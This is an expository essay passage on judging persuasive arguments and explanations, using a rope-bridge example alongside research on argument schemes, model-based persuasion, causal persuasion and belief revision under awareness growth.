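Instructing the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments did more to separate true cases from false ones. When Costello and colleagues did this, the rise in belief shrank to about 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. A persuasive argument is therefore better evidence if the speaker is under some constraint to be truthful, but the listener usually has to trust that the constraint exists.

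Another problem with warnings is that they are often frightening. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* reports that people were worse at spotting fallacies in arguments that a language model had reworded to appeal to emotion. The 2025 study also found that people rated arguments evoking fear, sadness or enjoyment as more convincing than unemotional ones. A vivid account of the drop beneath the bridge might make the traveller less likely to notice that the stranger hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the cable.

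### Checking and finding

A listener can check an argument as well as notice how it feels. When Alexander's essay *Epistemic learned helplessness* appeared in an earlier posting on the forum LessWrong, under his pseudonym Yvain, one reader replied that understanding an argument is very different from being unable to counter it. Listeners have checked an argument if they can explain why each step follows, but not if they merely have no reply. Another reader pointed out that people known to be easy to persuade tend to attract dishonest persuaders.

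*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review, gives reasons to think that checking arguments favours the truth, and reasons to doubt it. A true explanation is consistent with itself and with what people have observed, whereas a false one often contains a hidden contradiction. But a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can choose whatever premises and reasoning the listener will find most appealing.

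Jones and colleagues' AI advisors abandoned 8% of the false answers they had to defend, but only 1 of 1,467 true ones. Many of the abandoned answers were to a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The advisor had to argue that the starter reached half its tenth-day size on day 5, but the correct answer is day 9, because the starter doubles between day 9 and day 10. An advisor's retreat is strong evidence against its claim, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence for the claim, particularly since the newer GPT-5 did not retreat in any of its 702 conversations.

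Working through the reasoning seems to help AI listeners too. *Reasoning or Rambling?* reports 2025 experiments in which explicit reasoning made AI agents up to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers on objective tasks, but also made them 21 percentage points more persuasive on average.

Another advantage of checking an argument is that it can be much less work than finding one. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical version of this. A speaker has a list of facts and must work out whether any selection of them would raise the listener's belief in a claim above a threshold. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so the speaker may have to try many combinations, and a list of thirty facts has more than a billion. The listener only has to work out the probability of the claim given the facts reported.

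Wojtowicz proves that the speaker's problem is NP-complete. This means one can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Similarly, a reader can follow in an hour a mathematical proof that took years to discover. This is a good reason to listen to arguments even when all the facts are public. An engineer might spend a career learning which combination of small faults brings down a rope bridge, then explain it to a traveller in five minutes.

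However, the listener in this model checks only whether the reported facts support the claim, and the speaker still chooses which facts to report. Suppose the bridge hangs from twenty strands. Each strand has a 20% chance of being frayed if the bridge is safe and a 50% chance if it is unsafe, independently of the others. If a stranger picks three strands at random and all three are frayed, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or 15.6. The traveller's estimate of the probability that the bridge is unsafe should then rise from 1% to 14%.

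But a stranger who wants the traveller to turn back can look through all twenty strands and point out three frayed ones. At least three strands are frayed on 79% of safe bridges and almost every unsafe one, so the ratio is only 1.26, and the estimate should rise to 1.3%. The traveller could examine the three strands, confirm everything the stranger said, and still be badly misled. The traveller can avoid this by checking the other seventeen. If ten of the twenty strands are frayed, the ratio is about 87, but if only four are, the bridge should seem safer than it did before the stranger spoke.

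In a case like this, the difficulty of finding an argument does not protect the listener, because a speaker can easily pick out frayed strands. Wojtowicz makes the same point about selecting convenient measurements from a larger set. A similar caution applies to an explanation that a speaker has fitted to past data.

### Taking an argument for action apart

To check an argument, a listener needs to know where it might fail. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) gives a standard form for arguments about what to do: in circumstances R, the agent should do action A to reach new circumstances S, which achieve goal G and promote value V. The goal is what the agent wants from the new circumstances, and the value is the reason for wanting it.

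Both arguments fit this form. The traveller argues that the bridge is sound (R), so they should cross it (A) to be on the far bank (S) before dark (G), which saves time (V). The stranger argues that the cable has rusted through (R), so the traveller should take the road (A) to reach the far bank late (S) but unhurt (G), which protects the traveller's life (V).

Each argument is based on a transition system, which has a set of states, including the current one, a set of agents, and the actions each agent can take. A joint action consists of one action by every agent, whether or not they are cooperating. The transition function τ(q, j) gives the state that follows when the agents perform joint action j in state q. Each transition has a label for every value, showing whether it promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

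This function has no probabilities, unlike the traveller's transition model. In *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent chance by adding an agent called Nature. At the bridge, the man by the post either cuts the rope or leaves it alone, and Nature either breaks the planks or doesn't. Crossing is therefore part of four joint actions, and only one of them takes the traveller to the far bank.

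Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide the reasoning into three stages and list seventeen "critical questions" that an opponent can raise. Eight of these apply to the first stage, building the transition system. The opponent can use four of them to challenge whether the circumstances, the action, its consequences and the goal are possible. The opponent can use the other four to challenge whether the value is legitimate, whether the action has the stated consequences, whether those consequences achieve the goal, and whether they promote the value.

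In the second stage, the agent decides which state it is in and which joint action to expect. It asks whether its beliefs about the circumstances are correct and whether the other agents will do their part.

The third stage, choosing, has seven questions. Three are about other ways to get the same consequences, goal or value. Two are about side effects that damage the value in question or another one. The last two are whether the action promotes some further value and whether it rules out a different action that would.

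Both the stranger and the traveller can use these questions. Here are some of the objections they might raise.

| Question | Stranger's objection to crossing | Traveller's objection to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as believed? | The cable has rusted through | The rust is only on the surface |
| Does the action have the stated consequences? | Crossing will put you in the river | A cable in that state can still hold one person |
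| Will the other agents do their part? | The man by the post will cut the rope | He is a shepherd minding his sheep |
| Is there another way to promote the value? | You could save time by hiring a horse | I could protect myself with a safety line |
| Does the action damage another value? | You are risking your life | The road will cost me half a day |

Only the second question directly challenges a transition model. The stranger can use it to challenge the traveller's belief that crossing leads to the far bank, and the traveller can use it to challenge the stranger's belief that a rusty cable will break. The two might agree completely about what rust does to cables and disagree only about whether this one has rusted. That disagreement falls under the first question, and somebody could settle it by looking at the cable.

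A threat raises the third question. If the man by the post says "cross and I will cut the rope", he and the traveller can agree about every transition in the system, including that the traveller will fall if he is on the bridge when the rope is cut. They differ over which joint action will happen.

Objections also differ in force. Wyner and colleagues wrote a program that criticises arguments about policy, such as a proposal to reduce road deaths with speed cameras. It first looks for objections that would defeat the proposal, for example that the action is impossible or would not promote the stated value. It then raises points that the proposer may accept without abandoning the proposal, such as the loss of privacy or the chance that motorists won't slow down.

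An argument that is mistaken about the circumstances can still recommend the right action. If the stranger is wrong about the bridge's cable but the planks are rotten, taking the road still protects the traveller's life. The traveller would be foolish to cross just because the stranger's first premise was false.

### What the questions cannot settle

The method shows where people disagree but not who is right. Wyner and colleagues say that their program cannot question or justify its own model, and that disputes about what causes what would require other kinds of argument. Questions about what is possible are especially awkward, because the person objecting may have left some states out of their own model. A traveller who has never heard of the dam upstream might wrongly object that a flood is not a possible consequence of crossing.

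Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, note that an audience that accepts the conclusion of a proof it cannot follow does so on the speaker's authority. For a traveller who knows nothing about steel, an hour's lecture on corrosion is therefore mostly testimony, and deserves about as much trust as the lecturer does.

They also stress that people can agree on all the facts and still reasonably choose differently because they rank values differently. If the stranger would never risk a life to save half a day, and the traveller would accept a 3% risk, neither is necessarily mistaken. The stranger's advice to take the road then includes a value judgement, which the traveller is free to reject while still accepting what the stranger said about the bridge.

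The original questions cover whether the other agents will do their part, but provide no way to weigh how likely this is. In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add expected values to address this. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

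Gains and losses here are measured from the payoff of 1 that a player can always secure by defecting. For a player who cares half as much about the other's gains as about their own, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 3.5 if the other player cooperates. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. The two choices are equal when the other player has a two-thirds chance of cooperating, and below that the player should cooperate. The player therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below two thirds, and doesn't need a full account of the other's motives.

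The bridge example has a similar crossover, at about a 5% chance that the man will cut the rope. Knowing this makes the remaining disagreement more precise, but the traveller still has to estimate that probability.

### What an inspection is worth

Often the best response to an argument is to check its claim directly. Suppose the traveller can inspect the bridge and find out for certain whether it will hold. The traveller will then cross if it is safe, for a payoff of 10, and take the road if it isn't, for a payoff of 4. If the chance of failure is p, the expected payoff with an inspection is 10(1 − p) + 4p, or 10 − 6p, before subtracting any loss from inspecting. Without an inspection, it is the larger of 10 − 100p for crossing and 4 for the road. The traveller should inspect only if the loss from inspecting is no more than the difference between these two payoffs.

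| Chance of failure | Best choice without inspecting | Value of that choice | Value with a certain inspection | Most the inspection is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Cross | 9.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 3.7% | Cross | 6.3 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| 6.0% | Either | 4.0 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| 8.6% | Road | 4.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 15.4% | Road | 4.0 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

After a stranger's warning, the estimate is 3.7% if trust in the stranger is 0.8 and 8.6% if it is 0.95. At 3.7% the warning isn't strong enough to send the traveller round by road, but it raises the value of an inspection from 0.9 to 3.5. If the effort of looking at the cable is 2 on the same scale, the warning makes looking worthwhile. At 8.6% the traveller would take the road, and an inspection is worth even more because the bridge is probably fine and looking could save a needless detour.

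An argument can also shorten the inspection. A traveller who hears only "that bridge will fall" may have to examine every plank and knot, whereas one who hears that the cable has rusted at the near post can start there. This helps even a traveller so easily persuaded that finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. That traveller can use the argument to decide where to look first, then check elsewhere too, in case the stranger has picked out the one bad spot on a good bridge.

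Real inspections miss things. Suppose a quick inspection never raises a false alarm but catches only half of unsafe bridges. The inspection is worth about 1.7 when the chance of failure is 3.7%, and 1.4 when the chance is 8.6%. At 15.4% it is worth nothing, because the traveller would take the road even if the inspection found no fault, since the chance of failure would still be 8.3%. A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the listener does.

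Sometimes the listener can't check at all. The evidence may be across the river, the only engineer may be a day's walk away, or crossing the bridge may be the only conclusive test. Inspection also can't reveal a decision that somebody has yet to make. The traveller can find out whether the man by the post has a knife, but not whether he will use it. In these cases the traveller has to act on the estimate as it stands, crossing if it is 3.7% and taking the road if it is 8.6%.

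The stranger's reaction to a proposed check may still help the traveller judge the warning. A rival who has invented the rust has much more reason than an honest engineer to object to the traveller spending a minute looking at the cable. If the stranger insists there is no time to look, and nothing about the bridge explains the hurry, the traveller should trust the warning less.

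## How can a speaker mislead an agent by offering it a new explanation?

A traveller can check every fact in a stranger's argument and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the bridge groaned when the last person crossed, and both the traveller and the stranger heard it. The traveller believes that any rope bridge groans on about one crossing in ten, whatever its condition, so the noise doesn't change the traveller's estimate of a 1% chance of failure. The stranger then says that bridges groan when they are about to give way. The stranger has reported no new observation, but a traveller who accepts this explanation will treat the same noise as evidence that the bridge is about to fail.

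### Choosing the explanation that fits best

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyzes how much a speaker can achieve in this way. In the paper, a model gives the probability of the past data in each possible state of the world. The listener starts with its own model and a prior belief about the states, such as a 1% belief that the bridge will fail. When a speaker proposes another model, the listener calculates the probability of the data under each model, averaging over the states according to its prior. It adopts the model that makes the data more probable, or the speaker's model if they tie, and then uses that model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

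In the main example, an investor is thinking of backing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely and assumes the rate has stayed the same. Under this model, the record has a probability of 1/60, and the next company has a 57% chance of success.

The entrepreneur replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If the success rate changed then, the two failures had a probability of 1/3 and the three successes had a probability of 1/4, which gives the whole record a probability of 1/12. That is five times as high as under a constant rate. The investor adopts this model and now gives the next company an 80% chance of success. In the example the rate never changed, so the investor has replaced a true model with a false one.

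Preferring the model that fits best is reasonable if the listener thought the models equally plausible beforehand, because the one that makes the data more probable is then more likely to be correct. But the entrepreneur chose where to divide the record after looking at it, and the investor doesn't account for that or for the entrepreneur's motives.

### How far an explanation can move a belief

The speaker's model has to fit the data, which limits the beliefs the speaker can produce. Let m be the listener's prior belief in some state, and q the belief that the speaker wants to produce. Suppose that under the speaker's model, the data have probability L if that state holds and probability D overall. By Bayes' rule, q = m × L/D. Since L is at most 1, D is at most m/q.

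A model that raises a belief from 1% to 10% can assign the data a probability of at most 0.1, and one that raises it to 50% can assign at most 0.02. The more an explanation changes the listener's belief, the worse it has to fit the data. For example, a sign that appears only when a bridge is about to fail should be rare, because bridges seldom fail.

The listener adopts the speaker's model only if it fits the data at least as well as the listener's own. If the listener's own model gives the data probability d, the highest belief the speaker can produce is m/d, or 100% if m/d is more than 1. At the bridge, m is 1% and d is 0.1, so the stranger can raise the traveller's estimate to at most 10%. Crossing is then worth 0 and the road is worth 4, so the traveller takes the road.

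To achieve this, the stranger says that failing bridges always groan and that sound ones groan on about 9% of crossings. The groan then has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091, or 0.1, the same as under the traveller's own model. If the stranger instead said that sound bridges never groan, the groan would have a probability of only 0.01, and the traveller would reject the story.

| Probability of the data under the traveller's own model | Highest estimate of failure the stranger can produce | Traveller's choice |
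|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | Cross |
| 0.20 | 5% | Cross |
| 0.167 | 6% | Either |
| 0.10 | 10% | Road |
| 0.05 | 20% | Road |
| 0.01 or less | 100% | Road |

These figures are for a traveller who will consider any model. A speaker will find it harder to persuade a traveller who dismisses some models as too implausible.

The table also shows that a listener is easiest to mislead when its own model fits badly. A model can fit badly because it is wrong, but a true model also fits badly when the world is very random. Suppose the traveller correctly believes that a noisier bridge groans at random on half of all crossings, and has listened to seven crossings. Any particular sequence of groans and silences has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%. The stranger can say that bridges always make exactly this sequence before they fall, and that safe bridges never do. The stranger's story gives the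 sequence a probability of 1%, so the traveller adopts the story and becomes certain that the bridge will fall.

Few people would accept a story that blatant, but milder versions are common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam looked at a type of stock-market analysis based on the idea that a share price bounces between a floor and a ceiling. When the floor and ceiling were chosen afterwards, this idea made Amazon's share prices in January 2019 four times as probable as the theory that the price moved at random did.

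More data can therefore help a misleading speaker if the listener could interpret the data in more than one way. But enough data that the listener will interpret in only one way will prevent the speaker from convincing the listener of any given false conclusion, however much ambiguous data the speaker also has.

### A test with investors and advisors

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested these ideas with people recruited online. Advisors and investors saw the same ten-year record of an imaginary company's successes and failures. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success depended on who was in charge. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive, and a more accurate estimate meant a better chance of winning a £3.75 bonus.

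The advisor sent the investor a story consisting of three numbers: the year of the change, the success rate before it and the success rate after it. One third of advisors gained from a high estimate, one third from a low estimate and one third from an accurate one. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of advisor they had.

In one version, with 360 participants, the advisors knew the true numbers. In another, with 360 more, the advisors knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were aware of this. Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisors wanted in both versions. The second result is more striking because the advisors had no private knowledge to pass on. Investors might still sensibly listen to someone who is better at reading a chart, but that wouldn't justify shifting their estimates towards whatever benefited the advisor.

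Advisors also seemed to understand that a story has to fit the data. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current success rate and understated the earlier one. An advisor can make such a story fit by claiming a different date for the change of chief executive, so that more of the good years fall under the current one.

The 360 participants in the second version then played five more rounds, in which each investor chose between a human advisor's story and a computer program's. In the first of these rounds the program's story was exactly true, yet investors chose the human's story 49% of the time. This means investors could hardly recognise the true story, but it doesn't measure how often advisors succeeded in deceiving them, because some advisors were trying to be accurate.

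In the other four rounds, the program always gave the true current success rate, but supported it with either the best-fitting account of the earlier years or a random one. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the program's account fitted well. Fit therefore matters even when the claim it supports stays the same. The effect is much weaker than in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, where people always choose the better-fitting story. One reason may be that the human advisors saw the program's story first and made their own fit better when the program's fitted well.

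### An explanation for every outcome

A speaker can also supply explanations before the events they explain. In *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024), the speaker offers several models, and the listener later adopts whichever best fits what it observes.

Aina's example is a politician who wants a voter to regard him as the rightful winner of an election, whatever the announced result. Suppose the voter thinks the politician has an 80% chance of winning. Before the vote, the politician says the count will be fair, but also spreads a rumour that officials will announce his defeat however people vote. If the officials announce that he won, the fair-count story fits better, and the voter believes the result. If they announce that he lost, the probability of that announcement is about 21% under a fair count that is 99% accurate, but 100% under the rumour. The voter therefore adopts the rumour and still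 thinks it 80% likely that the politician won. With only the fair-count story, that probability would have dropped to 4%.

A more elaborate rumour, in which officials are especially likely to announce a defeat when the candidate has won, could push the voter's belief above 80% after either result. This can't happen to a listener who follows Bayes' rule with a single model. That listener's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the present one, so if one result would raise the belief, another must lower it. This limit doesn't apply to Aina's voter, who changes models to suit the result.

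There is still a limit on how strong a belief the speaker can produce after every outcome. Each story's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to 1. The winning story for each outcome gives that outcome at least as high a probability as any other story does, so the winners' probabilities for their own outcomes must add up to at least 1. If there are n possible outcomes and the speaker wants a belief of q after every one, each of these winning probabilities can be at most m/q. So n × m/q must be at least 1, and q can be at most n × m.

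Suppose a traveller has no explanation of their own for a bridge's noises, and a ferry owner tells them beforehand how to interpret what they hear. If the traveller notices only whether the bridge groans, the ferry owner can raise the traveller's estimate from 1% to 2% whatever happens, which isn't enough to change their route. If the traveller distinguishes seven kinds of noise, the ferry owner can raise the estimate to 7%, and the traveller will take the road whatever they hear. Attending to more detail makes this traveller easier to fool. Uncertainty also makes the speaker's job easier, and with two states, two outcomes and a prior of 50%, the speaker can produce any beliefs.

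### Penalising convenient explanations

A listener can defend itself by being more sceptical of explanations that suit the speaker. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a listener who accepts such an explanation only if it fits the evidence better than the listener's own model by some margin. If the traveller requires the stranger's story to make the groan at least twice as probable as the traveller's own model does, the highest estimate the stranger can produce falls from 10% to 5%, and the traveller crosses.

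If the stranger's story is false and the chance of failure is really 1%, crossing is worth 9 and the road is worth 4, so dismissing the story gains the traveller 5. If the story is true and the chance is 10%, crossing is worth 0, so dismissing the story loses the traveller 4. On these figures, the traveller should dismiss the story unless it is at least 5/9, or about 56%, likely to be true. A very sceptical listener makes a different mistake. It accepts a model that suits the speaker only if the model barely changes its beliefs, so it rejects accurate models that would change them more.

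An agent can also combine the models instead of choosing between them, weighting each by how well it fits. This doesn't help the traveller, because the stranger can switch to the extreme story in which only failing bridges groan. That story fits ten times worse than the traveller's own model, so it gets a weight of only 1/11, but it implies that the bridge is certain to fail, which brings the combined estimate to 10% again.

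A low starting weight helps. If the traveller initially gives a story invented after the groan one tenth of the total weight, rather than half, the stranger can raise the estimate only to about 2%. But an honest engineer who recognises the groan is also explaining it after the fact, as most people who give useful warnings do, so the same penalty would lead the traveller to ignore the engineer.

It may also be hard to get people to apply a penalty at all. Barron and Fries told investors exactly what their advisor stood to gain, but this did not bring the average investor closer to the truth. Asking investors to interpret the record themselves before they saw the advice didn't help either, nor did giving them private information.

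### Asking for a prediction

A speaker can fit a story to old data much more easily than to data that don't exist yet. Jim Collins's 2001 business book *Good to Great* picked out 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, and explained what made them special. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' returns were eight times as probable if their performance had leapt as they were if nothing had changed. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than average. With those years included, the story of a leap fits the returns less well than the story of no change.

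The traveller can run a quicker test by waiting for the next person to cross. On the stranger's account a failing bridge always groans, so if the bridge stays silent, the stranger should agree that it is sound. If it groans again, the chance of failure on that account rises from 10% to 55%. A traveller who has accepted the story does better to wait for this one crossing if the delay loses less than about 4.9. But if the stranger is right, somebody else may walk onto a failing bridge while the traveller waits. Some true warnings also can't be tested early, as when a cable gives no sign before it snaps.

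A prediction is useful only if it rules something out. A ferry owner who can explain any noise can also explain silence, so the traveller should ask beforehand what would make the owner withdraw the warning. Requiring speakers to be consistent with what they said earlier achieves little. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a speaker who plans ahead can first say that the early data were inevitable and prove nothing, then offer the explanation they want believed when the listener has to decide.

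### Looking for rival explanations

The traveller might instead ask somebody with the opposite interest, such as the toll keeper who wants people to use the bridge. This should protect the traveller from a false alarm, but it can also lead the traveller to disregard good evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if two speakers want to move a belief in opposite directions, and the listener will consider any model, the listener ends up with its prior belief, whatever the data.

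The m/q limit explains why. An explanation that leaves the belief unchanged has q equal to m, so it can give the data a probability of 1. For example, the toll keeper can say that every bridge groans on a damp morning, whether or not it is sound. No explanation that changes the traveller's estimate can fit the groan as well. If the groan really was a bad sign and the right estimate was 15.4%, the toll keeper would bring the traveller's estimate back down to 1%. The traveller would then cross, and lose as much on average as if they had ignored an honest warning.

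The same result implies that jurors who hear skilled lawyers on both sides will reach the verdict they would have reached without any of the evidence that is open to interpretation. The result is weaker when listeners consider fewer models. In simulations where speakers could choose only how much of the recent record to count, competition moved beliefs only part of the way towards the prior.

An honest advisor is at a disadvantage against a misleading speaker, because a true account often attributes a lot to chance. In the entrepreneur example, suppose the investor will consider any model. The speaker can raise the investor's estimate of the chance of success to 99% if the advisor describes the true model, but only to 76% if the advisor argues for the correct conclusion with a false story that fits better.

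A stricter listener would accept an explanation only if the data ruled out every rival explanation. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) compares this sophisticated listener with a naive one, who accepts any causal story consistent with the data. The speaker in this theory can't falsify data but can choose which variables to bring to the listener's attention, so it supplies some facts as well as an interpretation.

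In one example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. To convince a naive employee, the school only needs to show that people with MBAs earn more. A sophisticated employee notices that high earners might simply be more likely to take MBAs. If that were true, the school could never convince the sophisticated employee that an MBA raises earnings, whatever variables it revealed.

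But suppose MBAs and high earnings don't cause each other, and people with more ability and better social skills tend to take MBAs and to earn more. The school then mentions work experience, which raises earnings but is unrelated to having an MBA. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, people with more experience would be more likely to have one. They aren't, so the only remaining explanation using these three variables is that the MBA raises earnings. The sophisticated employee accepts this after considering every rival explanation except those that involve variables the school left out.

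Correcting this mistake is harder than causing it. If an employer reveals the role of ability but not that of social skills, the MBA still seems to raise earnings. The employer has to reveal every common cause, and there might be dozens. The first speaker therefore has an advantage, because these listeners keep an explanation until the data refute it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listener, by contrast, would switch as soon as they heard an explanation that fit the data better.

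An agent that waits for the data to exclude every rival explanation can also fail to act on a true warning. Suppose the traveller thinks the stranger's account of the groan is 80% likely to be right, but can't rule out that the damp morning caused it. The estimated chance of failure is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. Crossing is worth 1.8 and the road is worth 4, so a traveller who won't change route without proof gives up 2.2.

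## What should an agent do when it hears of a possibility it had never considered?

A stranger at the bridge might say, "They may open the dam while you are halfway across," to a traveller who has never thought about dams. Every method described so far for weighing a warning starts from the traveller's own estimate of the danger, and this traveller has none. Philosophers and economists call this condition "unawareness", and they use "awareness growth" for the change that the stranger's remark causes.

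### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

Suppose the traveller thinks the planks will either hold (99%) or break (1%), and that nothing else matters. The traveller can use Bayes' rule to move probability within this list. If evidence rules out one possibility, the others share its probability in proportion to what they already had. But the flood was never on the list, so it has no prior odds for a likelihood ratio to multiply. The two listed possibilities also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a third.

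Treating the missing probability as zero would be a mistake, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. The traveller would have to ignore the dam even while watching the water rise. Zero is also a definite opinion about whether the event will happen, which somebody unaware of the event does not have. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that somebody who gives an event zero probability would be willing to bet their entire wealth against it.

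In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways a list of possibilities can grow. Suppose you go to the cinema expecting either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If you realise that the film could also be a drama, you have expanded the list. If you realise that the language could be easy or difficult to follow, you have refined the list, because each old possibility splits in two. The dam looks like an expansion, but this depends on how the traveller wrote the original list.

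### Leaving room for the unknown

One remedy is the catch-all entry mentioned earlier, for "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases the entry's probability on the agent's past experience of failing to foresee possibilities. If 3 of the traveller's last 100 journeys went badly wrong in unforeseen ways, the traveller might start with a rough estimate of 3%.

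In Schipper's example, an agent draws balls from an urn and expects red half the time, blue a quarter of the time and some new colour a quarter of the time. When it draws a green ball, it can take green's probability out of the quarter set aside for new colours and leave the probabilities of red and blue unchanged.

A catch-all can protect the traveller against a speaker who keeps thinking of new dangers. Suppose a ferry owner names dangers such as a flood, a landslide and a lightning strike, and the traveller gives each a 1% chance of being fatal. After five dangers, crossing is still slightly better than the road, which is worth 4. After six, crossing is worth only about 3, so the ferry owner has changed the traveller's route without offering any evidence. If the traveller instead takes the probability of each new danger from a 3% catch-all, the total stays at 3% however many dangers the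 ferry owner names. Even if every danger is as bad as a fall, crossing is still worth about 6.

The catch-all doesn't specify how much of the 3% belongs to the dam, though, and it has no definite payoff, because an unknown event could mean wet boots or drowning. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the idea makes sense from the agent's point of view, because to understand "everything else" the agent would seem to need some grasp of every possibility, including those it can't describe. They admit that this objection may rule out too much, since people have opinions about many things they can't define precisely. But they deny that a rational agent must always have a catch-all. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the catch-all and argues that standard Bayesian theory is well suited to awareness growth.

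Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, develop a more detailed version with "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for facts that an agent suspects it is missing. When the agent hears of the dam, it decides which placeholder the dam might fit, though it can be unsure. But if the agent was certain that it was missing nothing, their theory doesn't constrain what it should believe next. So the catch-all is most useful as a limit that the traveller sets in advance, and much less useful for estimating any particular danger.

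### Keeping the old odds

The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed and named in 2013. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) explain in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when an agent adds a new one. If s and t are old possibilities, and p and p̂ are the agent's probabilities before and after the change, then p̂(s)/p̂(t) = p(s)/p(t). The rule has this name because if the agent later ruled out the new possibility, it would return to its old beliefs by Bayes' rule.

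The traveller at the bridge had thought the planks were 99 times as likely to hold as to break. Let δ be the probability the traveller now gives to a flood that sweeps the bridge away. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the two old possibilities are each multiplied by 1 − δ, so their ratio stays 99 to 1. Crossing was worth 9 before and is worth −90 in a flood, so its new value is 9(1 − δ) − 90δ, or 9 − 99δ.

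| Chance of a flood (δ) | Planks hold, no flood | Planks break, no flood | Value of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 1.00% | 9.0 | Cross |
| 1% | 98.0% | 0.99% | 8.0 | Cross |
| 3% | 96.0% | 0.97% | 6.0 | Cross |
| 5.05% | 94.0% | 0.95% | 4.0 | Either |
| 10% | 89.1% | 0.90% | −0.9 | Road |

The rule fills in every column of the table except the first, which is the one the traveller most needs. Chakravarty and colleagues quote Karni and Vierø's remark that their model is "silent about the absolute levels of these probabilities". They add the condition that the results of different actions are independent of one another, so that the rest of the agent's beliefs follow once somebody supplies δ. For instance, whether gas drilling pollutes the groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether a shipment of imported gas explodes.

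The traveller's two routes may not be independent, since the same flood could also cover the road. If it would be just as deadly there, the road is worth 4 − 94δ, which is less than the value of crossing for any δ under 100%. The traveller should then cross however likely the flood is. A stranger who mentions a new danger on one route usually hasn't said whether it threatens the other, so the traveller should ask.

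### When the old odds should change

The philosopher Anna Mahtani points out a problem with the rule in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020). In her example, you are staying with your friend Bob, who rents a flat, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of one half. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the two statements must stay equally probable, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, which is absurd.

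The traveller can easily make the same mistake. The transition model at the start gave crossing two possible results, "far bank" (99%) and "in the river" (1%). If the traveller applies the rule to that list, "in the river" must stay at 1%, so the flood can take only a share of that 1%, and crossing is still worth 9. But if the list is "planks hold" and "planks break", the same rule and the same news from the stranger allow the flood any probability, and the traveller might have to take the road. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on the rule will give the right results.

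Steele and Stefánsson offer another kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house when they were supposed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship. Similarly, when Einstein told physicists about special relativity, they changed their relative confidence in different claims about how the speed of light would behave, including some they had already considered.

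Refining a list can have the same effect. At the cinema, you realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner has simple tastes, so easy language seems more likely. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before.

Hearing about the dam could similarly change what the traveller thinks about the planks. Perhaps they are green and damp, and the traveller had attributed this to the morning mist. If water from the dam has been soaking them every day, rot is more likely. Suppose the chance that they will break without a flood rises from 1% to 3%. Crossing is then worth 7 without a flood, and the traveller should take the road once δ exceeds about 3%, instead of 5%.

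Halpern and Piermont add that discovering you missed something can itself be informative. If you see somebody behave oddly and think you fully understand the situation, you may conclude that the person is irrational. If you then learn of a fact you had overlooked, you should consider it more likely that the person had a good reason. A traveller who has watched local people walk past the bridge and take the road might have thought them timid, but should be less sure of that after hearing about the dam.

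Defenders of the rule can reply that the agent in these examples takes two steps, first adding the possibility while keeping the old odds, and then learning something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing seems to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different pair of stages, in which the agent first revises its list of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to cover the new list. The traveller needs to remember to ask whether the dam explains anything they have already seen. If it doesn't, keeping the old odds is sensible, and Steele and Stefánsson agree that the rule is useful in such cases.

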